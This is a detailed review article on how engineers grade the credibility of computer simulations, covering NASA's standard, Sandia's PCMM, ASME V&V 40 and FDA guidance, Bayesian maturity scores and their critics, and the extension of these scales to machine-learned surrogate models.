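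The name "results robustness" is slightly misleading, because the factor measures how well analysts know the sensitivities of a result. A result that changes greatly with small changes in the inputs can still reach Level 4 if analysts have mapped those changes. As a rough guide, the standard defines "few" as less than 20% of the inputs and parameters, "many" as 20 to 50%, and "most" as more than half.

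The levels also depend on knowing which inputs are most influential, which counting the tested inputs cannot establish. Analysts who have tested 21 of 40 inputs cannot be sure that the most influential one isn't among the other 19. Physical reasoning will often help, but then the level depends partly on judgement. Combinations are harder still, since 40 inputs form 780 pairs. If "many" means at least 20% here too, Level 4 requires results for 156 pairs.

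In the use assessment, every level above 1 requires some similarity to earlier uses, so a model's first use can only reach Level 1, even if it is entirely within the validation domain. A decision maker who sees a Level 1 score therefore needs to check whether the use is risky, since the score may only mean that the use is new.

### Which simulations the standard covers

NASA does not apply all this effort to every simulation. A project first rates how much a decision depends on the model and what could happen if the decision went wrong. The standard suggests this matrix, which projects may adjust:

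| Influence of the model | Negligible consequence | Minor | Moderate | Significant | Catastrophic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controlling | Green | Yellow | Red | Red | Red |
| Significant | Green | Yellow | Yellow | Red | Red |
| Moderate | Green | Yellow | Yellow | Yellow | Red |
| Minor | Green | Green | Green | Yellow | Yellow |
| Negligible | Green | Green | Green | Green | Yellow |

A model's influence is controlling when it is the only information available, and negligible when the decision rests mainly on observations of the real system. Catastrophic consequences include death and the loss of a vehicle. Models in the matrix's red boxes should meet the whole standard. Project managers and NASA's Technical Authority decide together whether models in yellow boxes should, and models in green boxes have no pressing need to. The 2008 matrix made a model of negligible influence green however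 serious the consequence, but the current one makes it yellow when lives are at stake.

The Technical Authority is an engineer, or a chain of engineers, with formal power to oversee a project's technical work. Blattnig and colleagues explain that these engineers' funding does not come through the programmes they oversee, so a project manager under pressure has less influence over them.

According to NASA, even for a red box, the standard is compulsory only when a directive for the programme, project or office cites it. The agency highly recommends using it for critical decisions.

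### Thresholds, gaps and warnings

NASA sets no minimum level for any factor. Each project chooses its own thresholds, informed by the matrix above, and must record them with its other acceptance criteria. When analysts report results to decision makers, they must give the level for each factor and the gap between that level and the threshold. They must also warn of any acceptance criterion the model failed to meet and estimate the effect, at least qualitatively. A simulation that reaches Level 2 for validation when the threshold is 3 can therefore still support a decision, provided the decision maker knows about the shortfall.

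In its handbook, NASA places the acceptance criteria in the first phase of a model's life, before the model is designed. NASA also wants validation criteria fixed before testing starts, because people short of money or time may otherwise accept whatever results they got. The PCMM lacks this safeguard. The handbook weakens the safeguard elsewhere by calling the thresholds "optional", although the standard lists them among the records that a project "shall" maintain.

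The 2024 version keeps the out-of-limits warning in a somewhat different form. Analysts must keep to a model's permitted uses and to the domains in which it has been verified and validated, or mark the results with a warning. As before, the warning covers the type of limit, the extent of the breach and the consequences. The 2008 warning applied when a simulation "may have" gone outside its limits, but the 2024 warning states that it did, so analysts who cannot tell have no accurate warning to use.

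NASA's rule is more useful in one respect than the PCMM's later score for extrapolation, because the warning must include how far the model exceeded the limits.

A project can follow every requirement and still score 0 throughout, since the handbook states that compliance has no correlation with the levels achieved. Good documentation of weak evidence is a legitimate outcome, and the managers of Columbia's last flight lacked such documentation.

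### Power for the space station

The handbook illustrates a Level 4 score with a model that predicts how much current the International Space Station's solar arrays will produce when parts of the station shade them. The model simplifies the station's shape and largely leaves out the Sun's apparent width and light reflected by nearby hardware. Analysts compared its results with video and measurements from the station in orbit.

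NASA judges that the model meets all three conditions for Level 4 in validation:

- the measurements come from the real system in its real environment
- the comparisons span the whole range in which the arrays operate
- the agreement holds for every output

The first condition is clearly met, but the evidence for the others is weaker. The plot in the handbook shows one output, the current, for two arrays over one hour of an orbit, with two assumptions about how much sunlight the Earth reflects. The underlying study may cover more, but the handbook does not list the conditions tested. It also describes the match as good without giving an error or the criterion the error had to meet, both of which an assessor who followed the standard strictly would ask for.

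The example was possible only because the station was already flying. Many NASA missions consist of a single vehicle, so before launch there is no real system in its real environment to measure. According to the handbook, no model can then score above Level 3 for validation, so a threshold of 4 for approving the first launch would be impossible to meet. The level can rise later, because NASA allows a project to extend the validation domain when flight data confirm a prediction made beyond it.

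Measurements can also be wrong. The handbook describes misplaced pressure taps, thermometers skewed by a nearby heat source, and instruments too slow to catch a brief event. Tuning a sound model to match faulty data makes it worse. NASA considers it more dangerous when a faulty model happens to agree with faulty data, because nobody then has a reason to look further. To guard against this, the modellers and experimenters should understand each other's methods but not share results until both have finished checking their own work.

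One of the handbook's rules resembles the PCMM's cap. When a simulation's inputs come from another model, their pedigree cannot score higher than that model's credibility. The rule makes sense for chains of models like those of 2005, but it is hard to apply now that a model has several separate credibility levels and no overall level. The handbook also extends the standard to AI models.

### Medical devices

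According to the handbook, ASME's 2018 standard for medical devices, V&V 40, adapts several concepts from NASA's standard. Device makers use simulations to predict, for instance, whether a heart valve will crack or an implant will heat up in a scanner, and they may submit the results to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) when seeking permission to sell a device. Before V&V 40, makers and regulators had no agreed way to decide how much evidence a simulation needed.

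The procedure starts with the question of interest, which is the decision to be made about the device. The context of use then defines what the model will contribute to the answer and what other evidence will be used. Model risk combines the model's influence relative to that other evidence with the consequence of a wrong decision, especially for the patient. NASA's matrix has the same two axes. NASA uses them to decide which models the standard covers and to inform its thresholds, whereas in V&V 40 every later choice about how much work to do depends on them.

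There are 13 credibility factors. Two concern the code, three the numerical and human error in a calculation, and six the validation: the model's form and inputs, the test samples and conditions, and the comparison between model and test. The last two ask whether the validated outputs and conditions are relevant to the context of use. For each factor, the team sets out a ladder of possible activities and picks the rung that matches the model risk. The standard offers examples of such ladders, including these two:

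| Rung | Number of test samples | Comparison of results |
|---|---|---|
| a | One | By eye |
| b | Several, but too few for statistics | Numerical difference |
| c | Enough for statistics | Difference, with the uncertainty of either the model or the test |
| d | – | Difference, with the uncertainty of both |

A team may write its own scale for each factor, and the scales may have different numbers of levels. The letter given to a level therefore has meaning only within its own factor, and people are unlikely to average letters across factors.

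In November 2023 the FDA issued final guidance called *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions*. It covers models based on physics or biological mechanisms and excludes stand-alone machine learning. The guidance builds on V&V 40 but accepts a wider range of evidence, because a model of a heart or an artery cannot always be checked with a well-controlled bench test. This evidence can include data from patients, animals or populations, and records of how analysts calibrated the model.

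The FDA recommends that device makers do two checks. Before gathering evidence, the maker asks whether the plan, if it succeeds, would justify using the model. Afterwards, the maker asks whether the evidence obtained is enough. Makers can also show the FDA the plan before carrying it out. The guidance is not legally binding, but a company that ignores it has to persuade the FDA in some other way.

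### One blood pump, two uses

*Assessing Computational Model Credibility Using a Risk-Based Framework* (2019), by Tina Morrison, then at the FDA, and colleagues, shows how V&V 40 applies to a single model with two uses. The model simulates flow through a centrifugal blood pump, whose spinning rotor can tear red blood cells apart (haemolysis), and estimates how much haemolysis will occur. The question of interest is whether the damage is acceptable for the pump's intended use.

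The pump keeps blood moving during heart surgery in the first use and supports a failing heart, as a ventricular assist device, in the second. Both uses share the same geometry, equations and code. But an operation lasts hours, while a patient may depend on an assist device for much longer, so steady damage to the blood has more time to cause harm. The second use therefore carries the higher model risk, and Morrison and colleagues hold the evidence for it to a higher standard.

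On the ladders above, a team might set its goal for surgery at tests on several pumps and a numerical difference between predicted and measured haemolysis. For the assist device, it might want enough pumps for statistical analysis, and the uncertainty of both the model and the tests. Evidence that fully meets the goals for surgery would then fall short of those for the assist device, so a single credibility grade for the same pump model would be wrong for at least one of the uses.

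The maker can reduce the simulation's influence by gathering other evidence. If the simulation is almost the only evidence on haemolysis, its influence is high. If the maker also circulates real blood through the pump and measures the damage, the decision depends less on the simulation, and the model itself needs less supporting evidence. The extra test does not change how much harm a bad pump could do to a patient.

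### Who sets the target

The three designs agree that the required level should depend on the use. They differ over who chooses it and what follows a failure.

| | PCMM (2007) | NASA-STD-7009B | V&V 40 and the FDA guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the target | The project team, ideally with its customer | Project managers with the Technical Authority | The device maker, whose choice the FDA can question |
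| When | After the assessment | At the start of the model's life | After rating the model risk and before gathering evidence |
| If the work misses it | The team does more work or lowers the target | Analysts report the gap with a warning, and the decision maker accepts the risk or refuses | The maker gathers more evidence, improves the model, relies on it less or narrows its use |

If the target is set before the model is scored, nobody can choose a lower target to match the score. But a device maker that knows its data are limited can still describe the model's influence as small from the beginning, and a NASA project can choose modest thresholds. Both approaches therefore depend on someone outside the team who can object.

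That person's power varies. At Sandia there was often no such person, because customers left the targets to the simulation specialists. NASA's Technical Authority has independent funding but belongs to the same agency and wants the same mission to fly. The FDA has no stake in a device's sales and can refuse to allow it on the market.

When a model's credibility falls short, a company regulated by the FDA can usually postpone its product and run another test. NASA engineers with a damaged shuttle in orbit also have to consider time, since they have only a few days and whatever model is at hand. A rule against using results below the threshold would leave them with less information. A result with a clear warning is better than none, as long as the managers who receive it take the warning seriously.

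## Attempts to turn levels into numbers, and the case against scores

A list of six or eight levels does not tell a manager whether to rely on a simulation. Oberkampf and colleagues advised against combining the levels, but some nuclear engineers have tried it anyway. They have to judge codes that simulate accidents nobody can reproduce at full scale, and they want a value they can use in a risk calculation. Their critics object to the arithmetic, and some object to grading the work at all when the decision depends on the size of the error.

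### Arguments drawn as diagrams

Athe and Dinh, in *A framework for assessment of predictive capability maturity* (2019), began with the reasoning that leads from evidence to a decision. They used Goal Structuring Notation, which diagrams an argument with the main claim at the top, narrower claims beneath it and the evidence at the bottom. Their main claim concerns how well a reactor code has been validated for an application. The supporting claims concern the test results, whether the data apply to the reactor, and whether people followed the required procedures. They assigned each claim a maturity level.

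The PCMM's validation row puts most of these matters in one cell, whereas in the diagram a reviewer can accept the test results and still dispute whether they apply to a reactor. Kaizer, Anzalone and colleagues at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission also combined this notation with maturity levels, for models that predict when boiling stops carrying heat away efficiently. They ended with a judgement on whether a model can be trusted for its purpose, rather than a number.

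Athe and Dinh did compute a score. They converted the diagram into a network of probabilities and measured the distance between the target maturity and the achieved maturity on a scale from zero to one. The distance depends on the value assigned to each level. Suppose levels 0 to 3 have values of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, the target is level 3, and the assessors think levels 1 and 2 are equally likely. A simple version of the distance is then 1 − ½ × (1/3 + 2/3) = 0.5. If the values are instead 0, 0.1, 0.4 and 1, the distance is 0.75 for the same evidence.

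### A Bayesian network for a flood

Lin and Dinh (2020), in *Predictive Capability Maturity Quantification using Bayesian Network*, separated a model's predictive capability from the assessor's belief in it. A code written for solids might happen to predict the flow of water accurately at one spot, but nobody should believe that it predicts water flow well in general. Lin and Dinh therefore describe the adequacy of a simulation by a scenario, a level of predictive capability, and a probability that expresses the assessor's belief in that level, not a frequency of success.

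A Bayesian network consists of uncertain statements, called nodes, joined by arrows. Each node has a table that gives its probability for every combination of values of the nodes that point to it. Lin and Dinh's basic network has six nodes. Three represent whether the validation data are relevant, whether they cover the right scale, and whether the measurements are precise enough. These three point to a fourth, which represents whether the data apply to the intended use. The fourth node and a fifth, for whether the model matched the data, point to the sixth, for whether the simulation is adequate.

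Lin and Dinh explain the first three using water flowing through a straight channel at a Reynolds number of 5,000. The Reynolds number measures a fluid's inertia relative to its viscosity, and flows with the same number behave alike. The measurement error must stay below 50% of the flow speed. The last column below shows the result of applying their example probabilities to their four imaginary experiments.

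| Experiment | Reynolds numbers | Measurement error | Relevant | Right scale | Precise enough | Belief that the data apply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Curved pipe | 100 to 10,000 | 10% | No | No | Yes | 0% |
| 2. Straight pipe | 10 to 1,000 | 10% | Yes | No | Yes | 20% |
| 3. Straight pipe | 100 to 10,000 | Within the limit | Yes | Yes | Yes | 100% |
| 4. Straight pipe | 100 to 10,000 | 200% | Yes | Yes | No | 60% |

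Being 60% confident in using measurements that may be wrong by twice the flow speed is hard to justify. Lin and Dinh say they assigned such values arbitrarily, to express their view that the wrong scale does more harm than imprecise data.

The next table in the network works in the same way. If the data apply and the model matches them, the belief in adequacy is 100%. If the data apply and the model does not match, it is 30%, and if the model matches data that do not apply, it is 25%. For a model that matches relevant, precise data from the wrong scale, the result is:

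0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.40

The case study concerns a flood that breaks into a building at a nuclear plant and disables the emergency diesel generators. A code called Neutrino, which represents water as a large number of moving particles, predicts the force of the waves on the structure. Lin and Dinh accept an error of up to 20%. They had two benchmarks:

- In the dam break, released water strikes a fixed object. The error was 3.6%, and the experiment covered the scale of the flood.
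- In the other, solid objects fall or float in a fluid. The errors were 5.5% and 4.4%, but the experiment was too small to represent the flood.

The network gives a belief of 100% from the dam break alone and 36% from the moving solids alone. (The example probabilities above would give 40% for the second, so the case study presumably uses slightly different ones.) Lin and Dinh then weight the benchmarks by how closely each resembles the flood and how well the experimenters knew their measurement errors:

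0.73 × 1.00 + 0.27 × 0.36 = 0.83

So the output is an 83% belief that the simulation is adequate for the flood.

### What the 83% depends on

The weights come from a formula, m × E + n × R. R is the experiment's scale divided by the flood's, E is a value for how well the experimenters knew their errors, and m and n express the importance of the experiment and of the physics. With the values that Lin and Dinh list, the formula does not give the weights they print:

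- dam break: 1 × 0.1 + 3 × 1 = 3.1
- moving solids: 3 × 0.01 + 3 × 0.17 = 0.54

These correspond to weights of 0.85 and 0.15, which would raise the combined belief to 91%. The values of E also appear to be swapped. By the paper's definitions, better knowledge of the errors gives a higher E, but the dam break has the higher value even though it came without any information on its errors. Correcting this gives weights of 0.79 and 0.21 and a belief of 86%.

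Lin and Dinh tested how much such choices matter. When they varied the dam break's weight from 0.44 to 1, the belief ranged from 64% to 100%. When they set the probability for the question of scale to 50%, the belief fell to 71%. This is an advantage over a list of levels, because the team can see which judgement to examine first. But Lin and Dinh did not vary their high grade for the quality of the dam-break data, although somebody had read the data off published graphs. If the measurements do not count as precise enough, the example probabilities reduce the belief from that benchmark to 70% and the combined belief to about 61%.

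A bigger problem is that averaging can make weak but favourable evidence count against the simulation. The code did well on the moving solids, and the only fault was the size of the experiment, yet adding this benchmark lowered the belief from 100% to 83%. A favourable test of doubtful relevance should raise confidence slightly or leave it unchanged. Under averaging, a team could improve its result by not running the test. In *An Extension to the Predictive Capability Maturity Model to Assess Model Credibility*, Neal, Mullins and colleagues use Dempster-Shafer theory, which lets an assessor leave part of the belief uncommitted when the evidence is weak.

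Lin and Dinh also use the belief to calculate flood damage. They assume an error of 20% if the simulation is adequate and 100% if it is not, combine the two predictions according to the belief, and apply invented repair costs to 60 wave cycles.

| Belief in adequacy | Cycles with light damage | Moderate | Severe | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 21 | 39 | 0 | $36 |
| 83% | 0 | 60 | 0 | $50 |
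| 50% | 0 | 34 | 26 | $72 |
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 60 | $100 |

The paper takes 50% to represent a traditional assessment, in which the two benchmarks contradict each other, and concludes that its method reduces the expected loss by 30%. But the flood does the same damage whatever the assessor believes, and by this measure the best policy is to trust every simulation completely. The mixing also hides the worst case. On the paper's assumptions, an 83% belief leaves a 17% chance that all 60 cycles cause severe damage, but the table's 83% row shows no severe damage.

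Robert Youngblood of Idaho National Laboratory objected that belief and predictions were combined arbitrarily, which made the claim of reduced uncertainty questionable. Lin and Dinh replied that a crude method is acceptable at an early stage and that they would recalibrate it as evidence accumulated. That is a fair defence of a prototype, but it means nobody should yet use the 83% to make decisions about a power plant.

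### Levels have no fixed spacing

Maturity levels are ordinal, which means that they have an order but no fixed distance between them. An average needs distances. Suppose two projects have these scores on the PCMM's six elements:

- Project A: [2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2]
- Project B: [3, 3, 3, 1, 1, 0]

| Value given to levels 0, 1, 2 and 3 | Average for A | Average for B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3 | 2.00 | 1.83 | A |
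| 0, 1, 2, 4 | 2.00 | 2.33 | B |

The second spacing is at least as reasonable as the first, since the work needed to climb a level tends to grow towards the top. If the first two steps are worth 1 each and the last is worth d, A's total is 12 and B's is 8 + 3d, so B leads when the last step is more than a third larger than the others. The order of two averages holds under every spacing only when one project has at least as many elements as the other at or above every level. A has more elements at level 2 or above, but B has more at level 3, so the evidence alone does not determine which project ranks higher.

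The Bayesian method has the same problem. Lin and Dinh assign the values 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 and 1 to four levels of knowledge about measurement error. If the values were evenly spaced from 0 to 1, the same evidence would give a corrected belief of 73% instead of 86%.

Ordered categories can mislead even when they stand for a well-defined quantity. Louis Anthony Cox showed this for risk matrices in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008). A risk matrix rates a hazard's probability and consequence separately, but the risk is their product. Suppose both run from 0 to 1, anything below 0.5 is low, and a hazard with one high rating ranks above a hazard with none. A hazard with a probability of 0.40 and a consequence of 0.35 has a risk of 0.14 but gets two low ratings. It therefore ranks below a hazard with a probability of 0.10 and a consequence of 0.65, whose risk is only 0.065. Cox found that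 when likely hazards tend to be mild and unlikely ones severe, a matrix can do worse than ranking hazards at random.

This bears directly on NASA's matrix of influence and consequence, which helps decide how much checking a model gets. NASA can answer that the matrix is only a first filter and that projects may adjust it. An error of this kind would be harder to notice in maturity scores, because there is no true "maturity" to calculate and compare with the ranking.

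Defenders of the PCMM mostly reply that nobody should combine the scores. *Predictive Capability Maturity Model (PCMM)* (Swiler and Knupp, 2010) calls the model a communication tool that must come with a discussion of the supporting evidence. Used this way, a table with a 3 and a 0 does no harm, since the reader sees both. But the usual displays encourage readers to combine the scores by eye. On a radar plot with six spokes, scores of [3, 3, 3, 0, 0, 0] enclose an area of 7.8 square units, while the same scores in the order [3, 0, 3, 0, 3, 0] enclose no area at all. Bar charts avoid this problem because the order of the bars doesn't change their total area.

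### Grades and errors

Barna Szabó, an engineer whose company makes simulation software, makes the more basic objection that credibility is different from reliability. Credibility depends on whether people did the right checks, while reliability depends on how accurate the prediction is. A chart of levels cannot assure a customer that a spacecraft's safety margins have been predicted to within 3%. In Szabó's view, compliance with the NASA and ASME standards creates an "illusion of trustworthiness".

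Szabó instead wants an estimated error for each quantity of interest and a stated domain of calibration. Estimating the error requires a series of solutions that converge as the analyst refines the mesh or uses more flexible formulas within each block. The domain of calibration is the set of conditions in which the model's assumptions hold and for which data exist to set its constants. *The demarcation problem in the applied sciences*, a 2024 journal article he wrote with Actis, classifies model development by this domain. A project is progressive if the domain is growing, stagnant if it is not, and improper if the model is inconsistent or the method cannot control numerical error. Szabó thinks that most projects, past and present, are improper.

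The meshes in Corona and Orient's 2014 plate simulation did not converge, and the simulation lacked shear data. By his strict standard, Szabó would have to call its prediction unreliable, even though the error was only 4%. That seems right, because nothing in the analysis gave grounds to expect a small error. A PCMM table would also have shown both gaps, but not how much they mattered.

A defender of the PCMM can reply that its scores were never offered as a measure of error. Hills and colleagues describe the PCMM as a way to communicate how complete the work is. NASA's standard also requires a statement about uncertainty, so decision makers should not receive a chart of levels by itself.

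A better reply is that an error estimate needs support too. A decision maker who had asked only for the error in the 2012 plate study would have received a misleadingly small estimate. A low grade for the treatment of uncertainty would at least have given them reason to doubt it.

Szabó's rule also gives little help outside the domain of calibration. In one of his examples, a commander must decide whether a damaged helicopter can fly 250 miles to a repair base. The commander needs the probability of a catastrophic failure, but probably nobody has calibrated a model on helicopters with that damage. Szabó is right that the model is unreliable in that case, but the commander still has to choose. For routine design work inside a well-tested domain, his demand for an error estimate is the better standard, and a grade adds little.

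### Sound parts and an unsound whole

Engineers often build a simulation from several models, some of them from suppliers who keep the contents secret. *Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* argues that a simulation built from credible models is not necessarily credible itself. Errors that are tolerable in each model can add up as one model passes its results to the next, and coupled models can behave in ways that none of them does alone.

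When models feed back into each other, small errors in each can produce a large error in the result. Suppose one model computes how much heat a process releases and another computes how much that heat speeds up the process. If each round of feedback is 0.8 times the size of the one before, the total effect is 1 ÷ (1 − 0.8) = 5 times the original disturbance. If each model overstates its part by 2%, the feedback becomes 0.8 × 1.02² ≈ 0.832 and the total becomes 5.96, which is 19% too high.

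The 2026 paper proposes assessing how much each submodel affects the outputs that the decision depends on. Existing sensitivity analysis methods vary a model's parameters, but the engineer wants to know the effect of the whole submodel with its parameters fixed. The paper's closest precedent is ablation in neural networks. Engineers cannot remove a submodel, because the next model would lose its inputs, but they could replace it with a cruder version and measure how far the final answer moves. The paper is a review and does not test this.

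The argument holds against anyone who infers a grade for the whole from grades for the parts, but the PCMM does not require that inference. An assessor can score the coupled simulation directly, and the top level for validation calls for tests of complete systems. In *Assessment of the Predictive Capability of VERA—CS for CASL Challenge Problems*, Athe, Jones and Dinh evaluated reactor codes individually and in combination. Direct scoring does not answer the argument when nobody has data on the whole system, which is common early in a design and when suppliers cannot share their tests. An honest assessor would then have to give the coupled simulation a low validation score, however good the parts are.

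*Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* also criticizes credibility frameworks for relying on what teams report about their own work, which others have few ways to verify. The independent reviews at the PCMM's top level address this problem only for teams that reach that level, and a buyer who receives a sealed model may not be able to arrange such a review.

### Do assessors agree, and do scores predict error?

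No published study appears to have had separate teams score the same simulation from the same evidence and measured how well they agreed. The nearest evidence is the scatter in scores within one team in Sandia's 2013 trials, which was not quantified. *Empirical Studies of Software Process Assessment Methods* (Goldenson, El Emam and colleagues, 1996) describes how software engineers had already studied agreement on their own maturity scales. Good agreement on those scales would not necessarily carry over to simulation, because judging whether a company follows a procedure differs from judging whether an experiment resembles a reactor.

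A study of simulation scores would take little work compared with the assessments themselves, but it would have to allow for agreement by chance. Two assessors who give only 1s and 2s, at random and in equal numbers, will agree half the time.

There also appears to be no study of whether simulations with higher levels make smaller errors. This gap is the more serious one, because most people who look at a maturity score will assume that a higher score means smaller errors. The study closest in design is *Evaluation and Demonstration of Predictive Capability Maturity Quantification (PCMQ) Method*, by Lane, Gorman and colleagues. It applied maturity quantification to GOTHIC, an established nuclear industry code, on one simple test and one complex test for which engineers already knew that the code worked. Such cases can reveal that a method wrongly rejects a good code, but not whether it would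 catch a bad one.

The 83% belief concerned the Neutrino code and an error limit of 20% on peak pressure. *Development and Application of a Data-Driven Methodology* (Dinh, Gupta and colleagues, 2021), from the project behind the Bayesian method, compares Neutrino's predictions with the pressure measured when a large oscillating tank threw waves against its end wall. The simulated and measured ranges differed by about 75% at peak pressure, which is awkward for the 83% belief, and by about 40% at the start and end of the cycle. The impulse, or pressure added up over time, agreed to within 10%.

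This does not refute the 83%, because the tank was a different set-up from the flood and a single miss is compatible with 83% confidence. To test such beliefs, someone would have to collect many of them and count how often they came true. Even 20 predictions, each held with 83% confidence, would be a weak test, because if the beliefs were sound, about 17 of the 20 simulations should prove adequate, but anything from 14 to 20 would be unsurprising. Zachry, an engineering firm that took part in the project, found many of the ideas promising but wanted further development before judging whether industry could use them and regulators would accept them.

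## Adapting credibility scales to machine-learned models, 2020 to 2026

Most credibility scales assume that people write a model's equations before a computer solves them. Engineers now also train neural networks on measurements or simulation results, and use them as surrogates for slow simulations or to represent physics that has no known equations. Sandia staff call this scientific machine learning, and by 2021 they were using the PCMM to guide their work on it. NASA, the FDA and an ASME committee have since started working on the same problem.

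### What is missing when a model is learned

Code verification compares a program's output with the exact solution of its equations, but machine-learned models "do not start with equations" (Oldfield, 2023, *Scientific ML for National Security*). Programmers can still test whether the training software does its arithmetic correctly, but passing those tests is weak evidence that the network has learned the right relation between inputs and outputs.

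Solution verification has a similar problem. On a fine enough mesh, halving the spacing reduces the error by a known factor. The nearest equivalent for networks is a theorem that a large enough network can match any continuous function as closely as desired, but it doesn't guarantee that training will find that network. Acquesta (2024), in *Evaluating a Credibility Technical Basis Towards Trusted AI for High Consequence Applications*, calls the theorem necessary but not sufficient in practice, because training can get stuck in a local minimum. A bigger network may therefore do no better, and there is no order of convergence to check.

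Training data also supply much of what physics supplies in a simulation. Engineers use data to set a few constants in a simulation, but the data determine nearly everything in a pure neural network. A pure curve fit scores 0 for physics in the 2007 table, so most such networks would also score 0, good and bad alike.

Training usually starts from random weights, so retraining a network on the same data can change its predictions. Validation evidence therefore applies only to the particular network that was tested.

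Some models combine equations with a learned part. Acquesta's example is an epidemic model with equations for how people move between susceptible, infected and recovered groups, and a neural network that represents quarantine. To test the training, the researchers generated artificial data from a network whose parameters they had chosen, then checked whether training could find those parameters. According to a summary of a talk by Acquesta, training found them even from limited data. It failed when the researchers supplied only the final number of recovered people, because many different epidemics end with the same number.

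This test closely resembles the manufactured problems used in code verification, and it seems to be one of the better substitutes when an exact solution is missing. It also shows that a learned term can fit the data and still misrepresent the process.

### Sandia's new rows

Data quality came first. Sandia National Laboratories' *Credibility in Scientific Machine Learning* (2021) describes a project that examined training data from non-destructive tests for the nuclear weapons programme. The team wanted to separate the noise that no model could remove from the uncertainty that a better model could reduce. Acquesta presented an adaptation of the whole PCMM in 2022, and by 2024 it had these elements:

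| 2007 element | Element for learned models | What an assessor asks |
|---|---|---|
| Representation and geometric fidelity | Data representation | Do the data represent the cases that matter? |
| Physics and material model fidelity | Domain awareness | Which physical effects must the model preserve, and does it? |
| Code verification and solution verification | Code and solution evaluation | Do the software and the training work properly? |
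| None | Explainability | Can people explain the predictions, and how good are the explanations? |
| Model validation | Unchanged | Do predictions agree with data kept out of training? |
| Uncertainty quantification | Unchanged | Which uncertainties could more work reduce? |

Data representation replaced geometry because a learned model can be no more credible than its training data. Domain awareness is broader than physics because people also use machine learning in fields where the knowledge worth preserving isn't physical. Explainability was added to the table because machine learning researchers rely on it to build trust, and Acquesta wanted someone to grade the methods they use.

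Sandia staff have not settled what to do with solution verification. Acquesta merged it with code verification and called the result one of the hardest elements to define. Sandia News' *Ensure machine learning results are accurate* instead lists "code correctness" and "solution explainability", so explainability replaces solution verification. This seems a poor substitute, because a customer can easily understand a prediction without knowing how large its error is. *Explainability, Robustness and Sensitivity of Clustering Algorithms in Scientific Machine Learning*, a paper on algorithms that sort turbulent flow into physical regimes, uses much the same list as Sandia News.

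Calling validation "unchanged" also overlooks how machine learning models are usually tested. Practitioners set aside a random part of their data, which covers the same conditions as the rest. If the data came from a simulation, the test involves no measurements. Acquesta lists the relation between this kind of testing and validation among the open challenges.

### Levels for explanations

Goode, Acquesta and colleagues wrote descriptors for the new row in *A Framework for Evaluating the Maturity Level of Machine Learning Explanations* (2024). Local explanations account for single predictions, and global explanations for the model as a whole.

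| Sub-element | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| If the model is a black box, why is a more complex model better? | No answer needed | Partial answer | Answer | Rigorous answer |
| Explanations | None | Some, local or global | Both kinds, and assessed | Both kinds, comprehensive and assessed |
| Review | Judgement only | Informal, within the institution | Formal, by people outside the team | By people outside the institution |
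| Assumptions that the model uses scientifically reasonable relationships | Relied on | Many strong ones | Some | None that are significant |

The first sub-element is a sensible compromise. Goode and colleagues allow black boxes but ask a team to show what it gains by using one.

The second is weaker. Goode and colleagues point out that an explanation approximates the model and may do so badly, yet the table requires no assessment of explanations until level 2. A team with a misleading explanation can therefore score higher than a team with none. Levels 0 and 1 of the last row are hard to tell apart, and assessors must largely decide for themselves what "rigorous" means.

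Goode and colleagues acknowledge that the field has no agreed standards for explanations and few tools for checking them. Their March 2025 paper, *Evaluating the Maturity Level of Scientific Machine Learning Explainability*, still labelled the levels "current state". Acquesta's 2024 presentation has no descriptors for data representation or domain awareness, so an assessor would have had to invent them to score those rows.

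### A learned model of a wing section

Kirsch, Rider and Fathi (2024), in *Credibility Assessment of Machine Learning-Based Surrogate Model Predictions*, carried out a full credibility assessment of one surrogate. The quantities of interest are the lift and drag coefficients of the NACA 0012, a symmetrical wing section that is a standard test case in aerodynamics. These coefficients express the two forces relative to the speed and density of the air and the size of the wing. In this study they depend on the Reynolds number and the angle of attack, which is the angle at which the section meets the air.

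The parent simulation, which solves averaged equations for turbulent flow, ran at Reynolds numbers of 2, 6 and 8.95 million and at angles from −10° to 10°. The finest mesh had 3.84 million blocks. Kirsch and colleagues trained a network on 90% of the results and tested it on the rest. In repeated tests of this kind, the typical error was about 0.0006 for lift and 0.0002 for drag. The lift error is tiny compared with the lift coefficient, which reaches about 1 in this range, but both errors measure only how closely the network matches its parent simulation.

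They trained the network 100 times to see how much retraining affected its predictions. Kirsch, Fathi and Rider's (2024) slides on the same study, *Credibility Assessment of Machine Learning-based Surrogate Model Prediction*, give training times of less than 20 seconds, so the repeated training took little time. Each run predicted only five test points, so there were only three to seven predictions at each angle. They used the gap between the largest prediction and the average as the surrogate's uncertainty, which was nearly always below 10%.

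They then extended ASME's formula for the uncertainty in a comparison with measurements:

U = √(U²numerical + U²input + U²experiment + U²surrogate)

In an invented example, the surrogate's drag coefficient is 0.0015 above the measured value, and the numerical, experimental and surrogate uncertainties are 0.0005, 0.0002 and 0.0006. The combined uncertainty U is then about 0.0008, so the model's own error lies between 0.0007 and 0.0023. This range excludes zero, so measurement noise and a coarse mesh cannot explain the whole disagreement.

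In the real results, the surrogate's error against wind-tunnel data was below 20% over most of the range. The exceptions were mainly for lift near 0°, where a symmetrical section produces almost none, so any percentage error looks large. The estimated uncertainty was generally too small to explain the error. The error also closely followed the parent simulation's, so more training would not have removed it. At a Reynolds number of 4 million, where nobody had run the simulation, the surrogate was about as accurate as elsewhere.

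The uncertainty estimate is probably too small. Kirsch and colleagues lacked the time and resources to include uncertain inputs, such as turbulence levels, which they concede could matter. Their measure of retraining also falls short of the 95% confidence that the formula assumes. If predictions are normally distributed, the largest of five is on average about 1.2 standard deviations above the mean, whereas a 95% band extends about 2.

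The study used the adapted PCMM as a guide to what to examine but assigned no maturity levels. For explainability, it offered a datasheet describing the origin and limits of the training data. The datasheet is useful but does not explain how the network reaches a prediction, so it would score low on Goode and colleagues' scale.

A follow-up paper, *Wholistic Credibility Assessment of Machine Learning-Based Surrogate Model in an Aerodynamics Application* (Kirsch, Rider and Fathi, 2025), covers a wider range of conditions. It compares performance near the edges of the training data with performance further inside, and holds back several points to test the error estimate. Holding back points is especially useful because it tests the estimate on cases that were not used to develop it.

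### Sixteen recommendations

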